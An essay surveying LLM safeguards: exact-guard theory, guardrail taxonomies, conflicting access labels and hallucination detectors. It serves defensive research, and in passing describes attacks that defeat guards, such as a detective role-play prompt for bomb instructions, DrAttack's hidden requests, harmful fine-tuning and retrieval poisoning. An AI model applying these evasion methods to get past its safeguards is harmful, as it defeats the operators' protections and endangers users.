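Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue for one general guard in *UniGuard*. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in up to five formats, including a single prompt, a long conversation and a log of an agent's actions. They then trained a guard with 0.6 billion weights to give the same verdict whatever the format. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, it beat the model they started from by an average of 45 F1 points. AgentDoG, which was built for agent logs, did best on the agent benchmark but worse on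 the two that tested compliance with written policies. PolicyGuard, which was built to detect policy violations, did well on its own benchmark but failed on the agent one.

The two studies are compatible, since Mo and colleagues divided the work by type of harm and Pham and colleagues varied the format of the input. A specialist seems worth having when the operator can reliably send it the right inputs. Neither study compared safeguards for different properties, such as fairness and attribution. The more basic reason those properties need separate safeguards is that the safeguards must observe different things.

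### Which rules a guard can enforce perfectly

A precise requirement may still be impossible to enforce without mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proved exactly when a perfect guard can exist.

In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is an algorithm that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The theorem assumes that the language model could produce any finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for any string and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

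If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string, the guard can run it on every output. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular string. The guard also takes a prompt as input, so they try every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces the string. The search ends because the model can produce any string. They then give the guard that prompt and the string, and its classification is correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, neither does an exact guard.

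For an undecidable policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings. If it misclassified only finitely many, a finite list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden string must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can scan the text and stop. A ban on any program that would delete the user's files when run is undecidable. Given any program M, one can write a new program that simulates M without touching the user's files, then deletes them if M finishes. Correctly judging whether the new program breaks the ban would also settle whether M finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Limiting the ban to programs that delete files within their first million steps makes it decidable, because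 a guard can run the program in isolation for that many steps and check whether it deletes any.

The theorem still applies when a guard has deeper access and reads the model's activations, because the search can recompute them once it has found the prompt and the random choices. It doesn't apply to demographic parity, which isn't a set of forbidden strings, or to "toxic" or "illegal" until someone defines the word as an exact set. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier result as showing that no algorithm can check every output against all legal and ethical standards. Amer and colleagues describe that result more narrowly, as one about outputs that describe programs.

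The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, because a guard's infinitely many mistakes can all fall on strings that almost never occur. For any pattern of use, some finite set of outputs accounts for, for example, 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else lets nothing forbidden through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted output at most 0.1% of the time. Such a guard always exists, but if the policy is undecidable, no single method can construct it for every such set. Real models also have a maximum output length, which leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, at least as a table of verdicts too large to build.

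A low average error rate gives little protection against someone who looks for the errors. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, one attack in 20 succeeds and each success costs at least $10,000, the loss is at least 50 cents per use, or $500,000 over a million uses. For rules about what an output means or does, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary.

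## The case for sorting safeguards by where and how they act

After choosing a property and a tolerable error rate, an operator still has to decide where in the system to put the safeguard. The *SoK* survey of jailbreak guardrails, which Wang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, starts from this choice and treats access to the model as one of six features. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research.

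### Six features of a guardrail

The *stage of intervention* is the point at which a guardrail acts. Pre-processing guardrails check the prompt before the model receives it. Intra-processing guardrails use the model's gradients or internal states during inference, when the trained model is running. Post-processing guardrails check the model's answer.

The *technical paradigm* is the method the guardrail uses to reach a verdict. It can be a set of rules such as a keyword list, a classifier or statistical test (which Wang and colleagues call "model-based"), or a second large language model. *Granularity* is how much text gets a single verdict: a token, a whole prompt or answer (a "sequence"), or a conversation (a "session"). *Reactiveness* is whether the guardrail's criteria stay fixed (static) or adapt (dynamic). The last two features are *applicability* to black-box models and *explainability*,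 meaning whether the guardrail gives reasons for its verdicts.

The table classifies Llama Guard, Token Highlighter and MirrorShield. Token Highlighter uses gradients to measure how much each token of a prompt pushes the model towards agreeing to the request. MirrorShield compares a prompt with harmless text of the same grammatical structure. The stages, the paradigms and MirrorShield's applicability follow the discussion in *SoK*. The other entries were assigned by applying its categories to how each guardrail works.

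| Feature | Llama Guard | Token Highlighter | MirrorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pre- and post-processing | Intra-processing | Post-processing |
| Paradigm | Large language model | Model-based | Model-based |
| Granularity | Sequence | Token | Sequence |
| Reactiveness | Static | Static | Dynamic |
| Works with a black-box model | Yes | No | Yes, according to *SoK* |
| Explanation | Names the forbidden category | Points to the tokens responsible | Only a score |

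### What access adds once the stage is known

*SoK* lists 45 guardrails and describes nine of them under the intra-processing stage. GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter use gradients. LLMGuardrail, RSAA, Circuit Breaking, EEG-Defender, HSF and JBShield use internal states. Wang and colleagues write that guardrails that use internal states typically need white-box access, and those that use gradients need it by definition. They also observe that intra-processing guardrails are basically all model-based. For these nine, someone who knows the stage can infer both the access level and the paradigm. The probes Google runs on Gemini fit the same pattern.

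This overlap follows partly from the definition of intra-processing, which already mentions internal features and gradients, so a guardrail could hardly qualify without access to them. The label therefore describes access at least as much as timing. GradSafe, for instance, judges the prompt, as a pre-processing guardrail does, but it counts as intra-processing because it runs the prompt through the model and examines the gradients.

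*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that is hard to classify. The paper gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to play a detective and "restore" a suspect's bomb-making instructions. A fine-tuned model writes several "mirrors", which are harmless sentences with roughly the same length and grammar as the prompt, and GPT-4o checks that they qualify. MirrorShield then compares how the guarded model spreads its attention over the prompt and over the mirrors.

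When a model processes token *i*, it gives every token *j* that it draws on an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. The model computes several sets of weights in parallel. MirrorShield averages them to get ā and calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ āᵢⱼ log āᵢⱼ

The entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token, and about 1.39 if it is spread evenly over four. For a prompt p and two mirrors l₁ and l₂, the risk score is a ratio of differences in entropy:

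RIU = |H(l₁) − H(l₂)| / |H(p) − H(l₁)|

Suppose the mirrors have entropies of 2.0 and 2.1. A prompt with an entropy of 2.1 differs from the first mirror by as much as the mirrors differ from each other, so its score is 1. A prompt with an entropy of 2.5 scores 0.2. If the score is below a threshold close to 1, MirrorShield simplifies the prompt or asks the model further questions, such as whether the request involves sensitive topics, until the score rises.

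Reading attention weights requires white-box access, so the black-box mark in the *SoK* table is doubtful. Pu and colleagues analysed the score on four open models. Their 2025 preprint, the version that *SoK* classifies, uses the same score and tests the full defence on three open models. An operator with a closed model could perhaps calculate the score on an open one, but the score would then describe how the open model reacts to the prompt. Wang and colleagues themselves write, in their discussion of paradigms, that MirrorShield judges prompts by the model's internal features. If so, it belongs with the other nine and is not an exception.

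For guardrails against jailbreaks, the access label adds little information once the stage is known. This may not hold for other safeguards. *SoK* records only whether a guardrail works with a black-box model, so it has no gray-box category, and its three stages leave out training. Fine-tuning needs white-box access but happens before any user types a prompt.

### Layers and tiers

Some classifications cover more than jailbreaks by dividing the whole system into layers. Ayyamperumal and Ge (2024) describe three layers in *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails*. They call them external, secondary and internal in their summary and use more concrete names later. The gatekeeper layer contains system prompts and checks that detect or reword hostile prompts. The knowledge anchor layer is retrieval-augmented generation, and the parametric layer covers changes to the weights.

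The scheme helps operators find alternative safeguards. To reduce bias, for example, an operator can add balancing examples to the prompt, retrieve balanced documents, or fine-tune the model on balanced synthetic data. Ayyamperumal and Ge list options like these for five risks, and only one of the 15 combinations of risk and layer is empty. But the list needs checking before use. Its protections from adversaries include membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a given text was in the training data, and its references for checking a model's self-consistency include Prescott Lecky's 1945 book on human personality.

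Ayyamperumal and Ge introduce their three layers as "different layers of model access", so their scheme partly classifies safeguards by access. But the three layers require only two levels of access, because an operator with an API can use both the gatekeeper and the knowledge anchor, while the parametric layer needs the weights.

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint from May, leaves training aside and sorts what remains into three tiers. External controls include prompt design, guardrails and decoding strategies, which change the probabilities of the next token. Internal manipulations include steering. To steer a model, researchers average its activations over prompts that involve a concept such as refusal, subtract the average over contrasting prompts, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

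h(steered) = h + αv

Here v is the difference between the averages, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. The remaining tier, system-level orchestration, coordinates several models. One may generate an answer, another may critique it, and a third may combine the answer and the critique.

The preprint describes external controls as black-box methods that work on models available only through an API. This is often wrong for decoding strategies. Some of the preprint's own examples, such as SafeDecoding, contrast the token scores of a safety-trained model with those of the original at each step, which is impossible through an API that returns only finished text. The preprint also classes in-context unlearning, which relabels or suppresses examples in the prompt so that the model disregards them, as an internal manipulation requiring white-box access, but anyone who writes the prompt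 can relabel an example in it.

The next table compares the two schemes with the access each safeguard needs. A dash means the scheme has no obvious place for that safeguard.

| Safeguard | Ayyamperumal and Ge | *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts for attacks | Gatekeeper | External controls | Black-box |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Knowledge anchor | External controls | Black-box |
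| Changing token probabilities | — | External controls | At least gray-box |
| Steering | — | Internal manipulations | White-box |
| Fine-tuning | Parametric | — | White-box |
| Debate among several models | — | System-level orchestration | Black-box |

Two classifications can both sort safeguards by place and still put the same one in different categories. AutoDefense uses several agents to decide whether an answer is safe. *SoK* puts it in the post-processing stage because it examines the answer, and the preprint puts it in the orchestration tier because several agents do the examining. Both placements are accurate, but an operator needs the stage to estimate how long users will wait and the tier to consider whether agents could mislead each other.

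In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) offer the most detailed classification, based on a review of 32 studies. It covers agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out tasks with other software. They list 14 quality attributes, such as privacy and fairness, and 13 places where a guardrail can act. Three of these places are stages of the work (prompts, intermediate results and final results), and the other ten are parts of the system, including the agent's goals, memory, plans and tools.

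Schemes that sort safeguards by place also match each place with suitable actions. A guardrail on a plan can block it, trigger a new attempt or send it to a person for approval. One on a knowledge base can isolate a source that someone may have poisoned. In an agent that pays invoices, for example, one guardrail could compare the plan with company policy, another could restrict which accounts the payment tool can reach, and a person could approve large transfers. None of these measures requires access to the model's activations or weights. This is a good reason to sort agent safeguards by place, since many of the points where an agent can fail are in the ordinary software around the model.

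### Predicting delay and finding gaps

We can partly predict the delay a safeguard adds from its position, before running any tests. Suppose a model takes four seconds to write an answer and a checker takes 0.3 seconds. A checker on the prompt adds 0.3 seconds to harmless requests and saves the four seconds whenever it refuses a request. A checker that needs the complete answer can't start until the model has finished, so a user who would normally see the first words almost immediately waits 4.3 seconds.

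Some post-processing guardrails need far more computation. SmoothLLM randomly changes several copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each, and takes a vote on whether the answers are safe. With ten copies, the model has to write ten answers, although it can write them in parallel. Wang and colleagues expect post-processing to cause such delays, and they measure them. For intra-processing guardrails, the delay is harder to predict from the stage alone. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, while a gradient-based method needs extra computation through the whole model, so an operator would also have to know the mechanism.

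Sorting safeguards by where they act also shows where a second safeguard could catch what the first one misses. Perplexity filters block prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability. This catches attacks that add gibberish to a request, but readable attacks can pass. DrAttack hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt, which can defeat other input checks too. A check on the model's answer could still catch the attack, because a successful jailbreak has to end in harmful output.

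Shamsujjoha and colleagues take their title from a model of accidents in which each layer of protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it. A danger gets through only where the holes line up. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the same attacks fool every layer, 10% still get through. Shamsujjoha and colleagues assume the holes are in different positions, but they give no measurements to support this and leave operational validation outside the scope of their paper. This assumption is risky when an attacker can look for prompts that fool all the layers at once, or when two of the layers are classifiers trained on similar data.

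Extra layers also add false alarms. Three layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests would together block about 5.9% if their mistakes are unrelated. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* warns that controls that each look acceptable alone can suppress too much when combined. Extra agents can also bring new weaknesses. The preprint cites research in which structured debate made jailbreaks more successful, and other research on attackers who manipulate the messages agents send each other.

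### Who can install the layer

The main weakness of these maps is that they show where a safeguard could go but not who can put it there. Shamsujjoha and colleagues come closest to showing this, with a scale of scope that runs from industry through organisations and teams to individual users, but the scale describes whose rules a guardrail enforces. A hospital, for instance, can require a check on an agent's reasoning and still be unable to install one because the model's provider doesn't reveal the reasoning.

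Ayyamperumal and Ge point out that the developer of an application often doesn't control the model behind it. Suppose the hospital buys its assistant from a software company, which rents the model from an AI company. The hospital may be able to filter what its staff type and receive. The software company can change the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the agent's tools. If the best remedy is a probe on the activations, only the AI company can install it, even though anyone could see from a diagram of the system where it should go.

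## Whether black-, gray- and white-box mean the same to everyone

Authors often use the label "black-box" for different kinds of access. The software company in that example therefore can't rely on the label when it searches the research literature for safeguards it can run on its rented model.

### One signal, three labels

Token probabilities are the clearest case. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, look for hallucinations by measuring how much a model hesitates. At each position in an answer, they take the probabilities of the likeliest candidate tokens and calculate their entropy. They then average over the answer:

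EPR = −(1/T) Σⱼ Σₖ pₖⱼ log₂ pₖⱼ

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₖⱼ is the probability of the k-th most likely candidate at position j. The four candidates after "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, have an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the next position has one candidate at 0.97 and three at 0.01, its entropy is 0.24 bits, and the average for the two positions is about 1 bit.

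Moslonka and colleagues call the models "black-box" in their title, although their method needs probabilities at every position. They use the term for whatever access a customer gets through a commercial API, and some APIs return log-probabilities for a few top candidates (up to 20 from OpenAI when they wrote). Their definition excludes access to the full set of logits and the model's activations.

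*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) applies "gray-box" to methods that use token probabilities and "black-box" only to methods that use just the generated text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, has no gray-box category. It covers methods based on logits and token probabilities under white-box models, defined as models whose internal parameters users can access. A customer whose API returns log-probabilities therefore has black-, gray- or white-box access, depending on the author.

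The terms are unclear partly because APIs differ. Wilson and Akrout write that gray-box methods are impractical for many commercial models behind restricted APIs, and also that commercial APIs commonly expose token probabilities. Both statements can be true of different APIs. But if "black-box" means whatever access vendors offer, its meaning changes whenever a vendor changes its interface. Even "strictly black-box" can be unclear. *RIB-Guard* uses the phrase for its GPT-4 target, but its list of what the defender can't access doesn't mention token probabilities.

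Authors also disagree about how to classify individual methods. To calculate semantic entropy, an operator collects several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Li and colleagues classify this as white-box, while Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, call it gray-box. But Moslonka and colleagues mention a "discrete" version that needs only text, because it estimates each group's probability by counting the answers in it. If three of five answers give 1859 as the year and two give 1861, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

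Semantic Density measures how close an answer is in meaning to other answers from the same model. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box in their table, but the formula they give weights each of the other answers by the probability the model assigned to it. An operator who receives only text would have to find a substitute for those weights.

Sources also classify activations differently. Casper and colleagues allow some activations under gray-box access, which they say comes in "many corresponding shades of grey". However, their table of auditing techniques marks methods that need activations as impossible with gray-box access because, they explain, it uses token probabilities as a common example of gray-box information. Researchers who study uncertainty generally classify activations as white-box, although Kang and colleagues count "partial embedding representations" as gray-box.

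The next table adds fine-tuning and training data, on which authors also differ.

| Type of access | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Moslonka and colleagues | Casper and colleagues; Kang and colleagues; Wilson and Akrout | Li and colleagues | — |
| Activations | — | Casper and colleagues, if limited; Dong and colleagues, for steering attacks | Kang and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Wilson and Akrout | — |
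| Fine-tuning | — | Dong and colleagues; Pantha and colleagues, for policy-gradient fine-tuning | Casper and colleagues; Pantha and colleagues, for model fine-tuning | — |
| Some training data | — | Dong and colleagues | — | Casper and colleagues |

### Four questions behind one label

Some of these authors disagree about the boundaries between the labels, but others are answering different questions. An access label can depend on whose access it describes, which model they can access, whether they can read or change it, and whether the label refers to the access a safeguard needs or to where the safeguard acts.

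Dong and colleagues apply these terms to attackers, Casper and colleagues to auditors, and Moslonka and colleagues to people running a safeguard. The same part of a system can look very different to an attacker and a defender. For example, Dong and colleagues class poisoning the documents a model retrieves as a gray-box attack. In one study they cite, planting five texts aimed at a particular question gave attackers a 90% success rate. An attacker has to get those texts into the collection, while the operator probably assembled it and can edit it without special access to the model.

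An operator using Llama Guard needs only the guarded model's text, but an attacker may have deeper access, to the guard itself, because Meta released the guard's weights. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access to the guard could search for a prompt that gets past it and also draws a harmful answer from the guarded model.

The survey by Dong and colleagues seems to misstate its definition of a black-box attacker. Their June 2024 preprint states that a black-box situation "restricts the attacker from observing the model's outputs", which literally means that the attacker can't see any answers. They almost certainly meant that the attacker can observe *only* the outputs. Their section on black-box attacks describes attackers who don't know the model's architecture or parameters, and it includes PAIR, an attack that improves its prompts by learning from the model's earlier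 responses. The October 2025 journal version contains the same sentence. Pantha and colleagues paraphrase it in the sensible way, so the slip did not carry over into their grid.

The classification also depends on which model someone has access to. Wilson and Akrout pass each answer to a separate embedding model, which turns every token into a list of numbers, and read the activations of that model's last layer. They check whether the sequence of activations develops more like that of a true answer or a hallucinated one. With Llama-3 as the embedding model, the method reads 4,096 activations per token. It is still black-box with respect to the guarded model, because all of those activations come from the embedding model.

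Perplexity filters, which block improbable prompts, are harder to place. They use this formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σⱼ log pⱼ)

Here L is the number of tokens and pⱼ is the probability the model gave to token j. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. Dong and colleagues describe such a filter without saying which model calculates the probabilities. If a small open model calculates them, the operator needs only black-box access to the guarded model. If the guarded model calculates them, the operator needs its probabilities for the prompt's tokens, so an API that returns probabilities only for the answer isn't enough.

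The ability to read a model and the ability to change it don't always go together, so customers can't always be ranked on a single scale from black to white. A customer who receives log-probabilities has some internal information and can use it to build a hesitation detector, but can't retrain the model. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change the weights without seeing them, but may not be able to build such a detector. Fine-tuning access can still give the customer a lot of power. Dong and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and then obtained harmful responses 95% of the time.

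Finally, some labels describe where a safeguard acts. Pantha and colleagues base theirs on "the level of access and intervention available within the model", which combines where a safeguard acts with the access it needs. Steering gets the same label on either basis, because it acts on the activations and needs access to them. Other safeguards can get different labels depending on which basis is used.

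### Five safeguards, reclassified

The next table answers the four questions for five safeguards. The last column counts only access to the guarded model.

| Safeguard | Whose access | Which model | Read or change | Where it acts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter run on a helper model | Operator | Helper | Reads the helper's token probabilities | Before the guarded model | Black-box |
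| Llama Guard | Operator | Helper | Reads prompts and answers | Before and after the guarded model | Black-box |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Operator | Guarded | Changes the prompt but not the model | Before the guarded model | Black-box |
| Human review | Reviewer | Guarded | Reads answers | After the guarded model | Black-box |
| Policy-gradient fine-tuning | Developer, or customer of a fine-tuning service | Guarded | Changes the weights | During training | White-box, or a fine-tuning service |

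Pantha and colleagues class the last three as gray-box. By access needed, two of them are black-box and one is white-box.

The label "gray-box" fits retrieval-augmented generation if developers train the retrieval system and the language model together, because that changes the model's weights. Usually, though, software pastes documents into a prompt, and the label doesn't fit. Pantha and colleagues describe the method as fetching information from trusted sources while the model generates an answer, which an operator can do with ordinary API access.

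Human review is similar. If developers use the reviewers' verdicts to retrain the model, the safeguard has both an internal and an external part, which is what Pantha and colleagues mean by gray-box. But Pantha and colleagues describe experts who verify outputs in real time, and those experts need to see only the answers.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is the hardest to defend as gray-box. Dong and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a gray-box *attack* because they have in mind users who fine-tune a model through a service, and a defender who relies on such a service has much the same access. By that reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning should also be gray-box, but the grid lists it as white-box. The paper's text adds to the confusion by discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback as a white-box approach and citing a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, which is the grid's only gray-box reference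 for policy-gradient fine-tuning.

The grid cites 27 works, and five of them appear under two different access labels. One paper can contain several techniques, so this isn't always a mistake. But a 2022 paper by Borgeaud and colleagues, on models that retrieve text from a huge database, is the only reference for both "knowledge base integration" (white-box) and "external knowledge integration" (gray-box), and it's hard to see how the two rows differ in access.

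Some of the five don't qualify as guardrails under the narrow definition that Dong and colleagues use. They place guardrails at the last stage of a model's life, when users interact with it, which excludes fine-tuning because it happens earlier. A human reviewer doesn't qualify either, because a guardrail has to be an algorithm. If one survey reports that most guardrails are black-box and another finds many white-box ones, they may have counted different things.

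### Are rough labels good enough?

Authors agree that access to text alone is black-box and full access to the weights is white-box. Their disagreements about the cases in between might not matter to an operator who only wants a shortlist of safeguards. A company that rents a model through an API, for example, can rule out probes and steering whichever paper's definitions it uses.

That is a fair defence of the labels at the extremes, but it doesn't cover the middle, where some mistakes are worse than others. If the company chooses the method of Moslonka and colleagues because the paper's title includes "black-box", and its API turns out not to return log-probabilities, it will find out on the first attempt. But if it skips the gray-box part of the grid because it has only black-box access, it will miss retrieval-augmented generation and human review, both of which it could have used, and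 may never notice. A reader of the survey by Li and colleagues could miss semantic entropy in the same way, even though the counting version needs only text.

The labels are safer to use for finding candidate safeguards than for ruling them out. Authors could avoid most of the ambiguity by stating in one line which signal a safeguard needs, for example "needs log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the answer". Operators could then check that requirement against their API's documentation.

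### Testing whether people agree

A classification is reliable if different people who apply it to the same safeguard choose the same category. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, tested a similar kind of agreement for verifiers, the tools that check a language model's reasoning. Yin sorts them into six levels, L0 to L5, by what a verdict rests on and what it guarantees. At L0, a verdict rests only on a language model's own judgement. A rater answers three questions about a verifier, and fixed rules turn the answers into a level, so two raters can assign different levels only if their answers differ.

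Access labels could use fixed rules too. Here is one possible set, in which the first rule that applies decides the label:

1. If the safeguard reads or changes the guarded model's activations, gradients or weights, it is white-box.
2. If it uses the guarded model's token probabilities or other internal information, it is gray-box.
3. Otherwise, it is black-box.

Under these rules, Moslonka and colleagues' method is gray-box, as is the form of Semantic Density that uses probabilities. Wilson and Akrout's method remains black-box. Yin classifies each mechanism separately when a system has several parts. The same approach would suit an assistant that combines document retrieval with a probe, since its operator needs enough access for both.

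Yin also ran what the paper calls a transfer test, applying the levels to two systems outside the studies that had shaped them: Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and a program that checks whether images meet printing standards. Neither required a new level. Yin put NeMo's three checks at L0 because a language model makes each judgement, and the printing checks at L1 or L2 because they apply fixed rules and measurements.

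This is fairly weak evidence of reliability. The printing program was Yin's own, and Yin did the classifying in both cases. The test shows that the levels can fit new systems, but not that someone else would assign the same levels. Safeguards at the same level can also perform very differently. In 30 runs per attack, NeMo's input check stopped every attack and its output check stopped none, though both are L0.

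Yin's measurements of agreement are more useful. They use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 70% of safeguards and each uses three labels equally often, pₑ is one third and kappa is 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

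Yin had four instances of a language model classify between 48 and 54 verification schemes. With explicit rules for borderline cases, agreement (kappa) between pairs of instances was about 0.77 to 0.84. Yin contrasts this with 0.445 under an earlier, vaguer version of the rules, but also reports 0.445 as the early kappa between a language model and Yin. If both refer to the same measurement, 0.445 should instead be compared with the later kappas between a model and Yin, which were 0.549 and 0.434. In that case, the clearer rules may have made the instances agree with each other without bringing them closer to Yin's own classifications.

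Instances of a language model may also share misreadings. Yin accepts that agreement between them shows only that the procedure is reproducible, and that a test with independent human raters is still needed.

None of the surveys compared above reports a kappa for its access labels, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured one. An easy way to start would be to collect the methods that more than one survey has labeled and calculate the agreement between the labels. For example, Kang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both class Lookback Lens, which detects hallucinations from attention weights, as white-box, but they disagree about semantic entropy.

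In a proper test, several people who hadn't written any of the classifications would read the original papers for perhaps 50 safeguards, including awkward ones such as Semantic Density and hosted fine-tuning. They would give each safeguard a single access label and separately answer the four questions about it. If they agreed on the answers but not on the labels, the labels would be the problem, and authors could report the answers instead. If they disagreed on the answers too, the more likely cause would be papers that don't describe clearly enough what their safeguards need.

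## Uncertainty: whether deeper access finds unreliable answers better

Language models often state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An uncertainty detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, so the operator can withhold doubtful answers, check them or pass them to a person. Researchers have built such detectors at all three levels of access and run several of them on the same questions, which makes uncertainty a good property for testing whether deeper access improves a safeguard. Some ways of scoring confidence need only text, although Pantha and colleagues list "confidence scoring" as a white-box strategy.

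### Black-box: stated confidence and agreement

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested several ways of asking. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered only 26% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 64 percentage points, which implies that it typically reported about 90% confidence. Its confidence scores still had an AUROC of 0.73, because it tended to report slightly less confidence when it was wrong. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can rank answers fairly well even when its confidence scores are useless as probabilities.

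Asking a model for several candidate answers at once helps. One prompt has the model list candidates and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 1. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might give 0.90 to Charles Darwin, 0.07 to Alfred Russel Wallace and 0.03 to "none of the above". With this prompt, Qwen3-4B's gap on HotpotQA shrank to 20 points and its AUROC rose to 0.80.

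Other black-box methods ignore what the model reports about itself and compare several of its answers. SelfCheckGPT samples M extra answers to the same question. A small helper model then estimates, for each extra answer yᵢ, the probability that it contradicts a given sentence *o* in the original answer. The sentence's score is the average:

U(o) = (1/M) Σᵢ p(contradiction | yᵢ, o)

Suppose a sentence in an answer dates *The Origin of Species* to 1869, and the probabilities for five extra answers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Their average, 0.70, is the sentence's score, so the sentence is suspect. Because each sentence gets its own score, an operator can see which part of a long answer to check.

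Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings, gives one score to the whole question. A helper model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "1859" and "It came out in 1859" count as one meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then:

SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If six of ten sampled answers give 1859, three give 1869 and one gives 1871, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

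Semantic entropy gives ten identical answers a score of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Like NeMo's check on extra answers, it misses a wrong date that the model repeats every time, and taking a hundred samples instead of ten wouldn't help. An operator can accidentally create this problem by setting a low temperature, which Kang and colleagues point out makes sampled answers more alike without making them more correct.

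The opposite error is also possible. Ten answers to "Name a book by Charles Darwin" could all be correct but different, which would make the entropy high. Disagreement is therefore a better warning sign for questions with only one correct answer.

### Gray-box: token probabilities

Someone who receives token probabilities can score an answer without sampling any others. The standard score is the average token log-probability, which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity with the sign reversed:

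S = (1/L) Σⱼ ln P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens in the answer and x is the prompt. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores −0.51. If the 0.3 token instead appears alongside nine tokens at 0.95, the answer scores −0.17. This looks much safer, although the doubtful token might be the date the user asked for. Some methods, such as MARS, therefore give more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the answer's meaning.

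Token probabilities also allow a different version of semantic entropy. Instead of counting the answers in each group, the operator adds up the probabilities the model assigned to them. Kang and colleagues give this formula, where C is the set of groups:

SE = −(1/|C|) Σᵢ ln P(cᵢ)

This version gives every group equal weight. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produce a score of 1.34 instead of 0.90, so a threshold chosen for one version won't work for the other.

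The gray-box version can sometimes give different scores to two sets of samples even when every answer within each set is the same. If the model gave the repeated answer a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.22, and if it gave a probability of 0.999, the score is 0.001. Counting gives 0 in both cases. With five samples, an answer whose probability is 0.8 has about a one in three chance of coming up every time.

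In experiments on seven benchmarks and four models, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that token probabilities remained informative in many cases where the sampled answers agreed. But token probabilities and disagreement between samples can both miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high probability.

### White-box: probes

A probe might catch some of those errors if the activations contain signs of falsehood that don't show up in the output. SAPLMA is a probe on one layer, trained on true and false sentences about several topics.

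SAPLMA is based on the idea that a model's activations reflect whether it internally treats a statement as true. It could therefore detect when a model writes something its activations mark as false. It is less likely to help when the model has firmly learned the wrong date, because the activations may mark that date as true.

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained on a different target, semantic entropy. To train one, researchers sample several answers to each training question, calculate the semantic entropy and label it "high" or "low". The probe learns to predict this label from the activations, so the operator needs no extra samples once it is in use, and nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. But ten identical wrong answers get the label "low", so the probe learns to miss consistent errors, just as semantic entropy does. In this case,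 white-box access lets the operator estimate semantic entropy with less computation, but it doesn't add any information about whether the answers are true.

### The same questions at three levels of access

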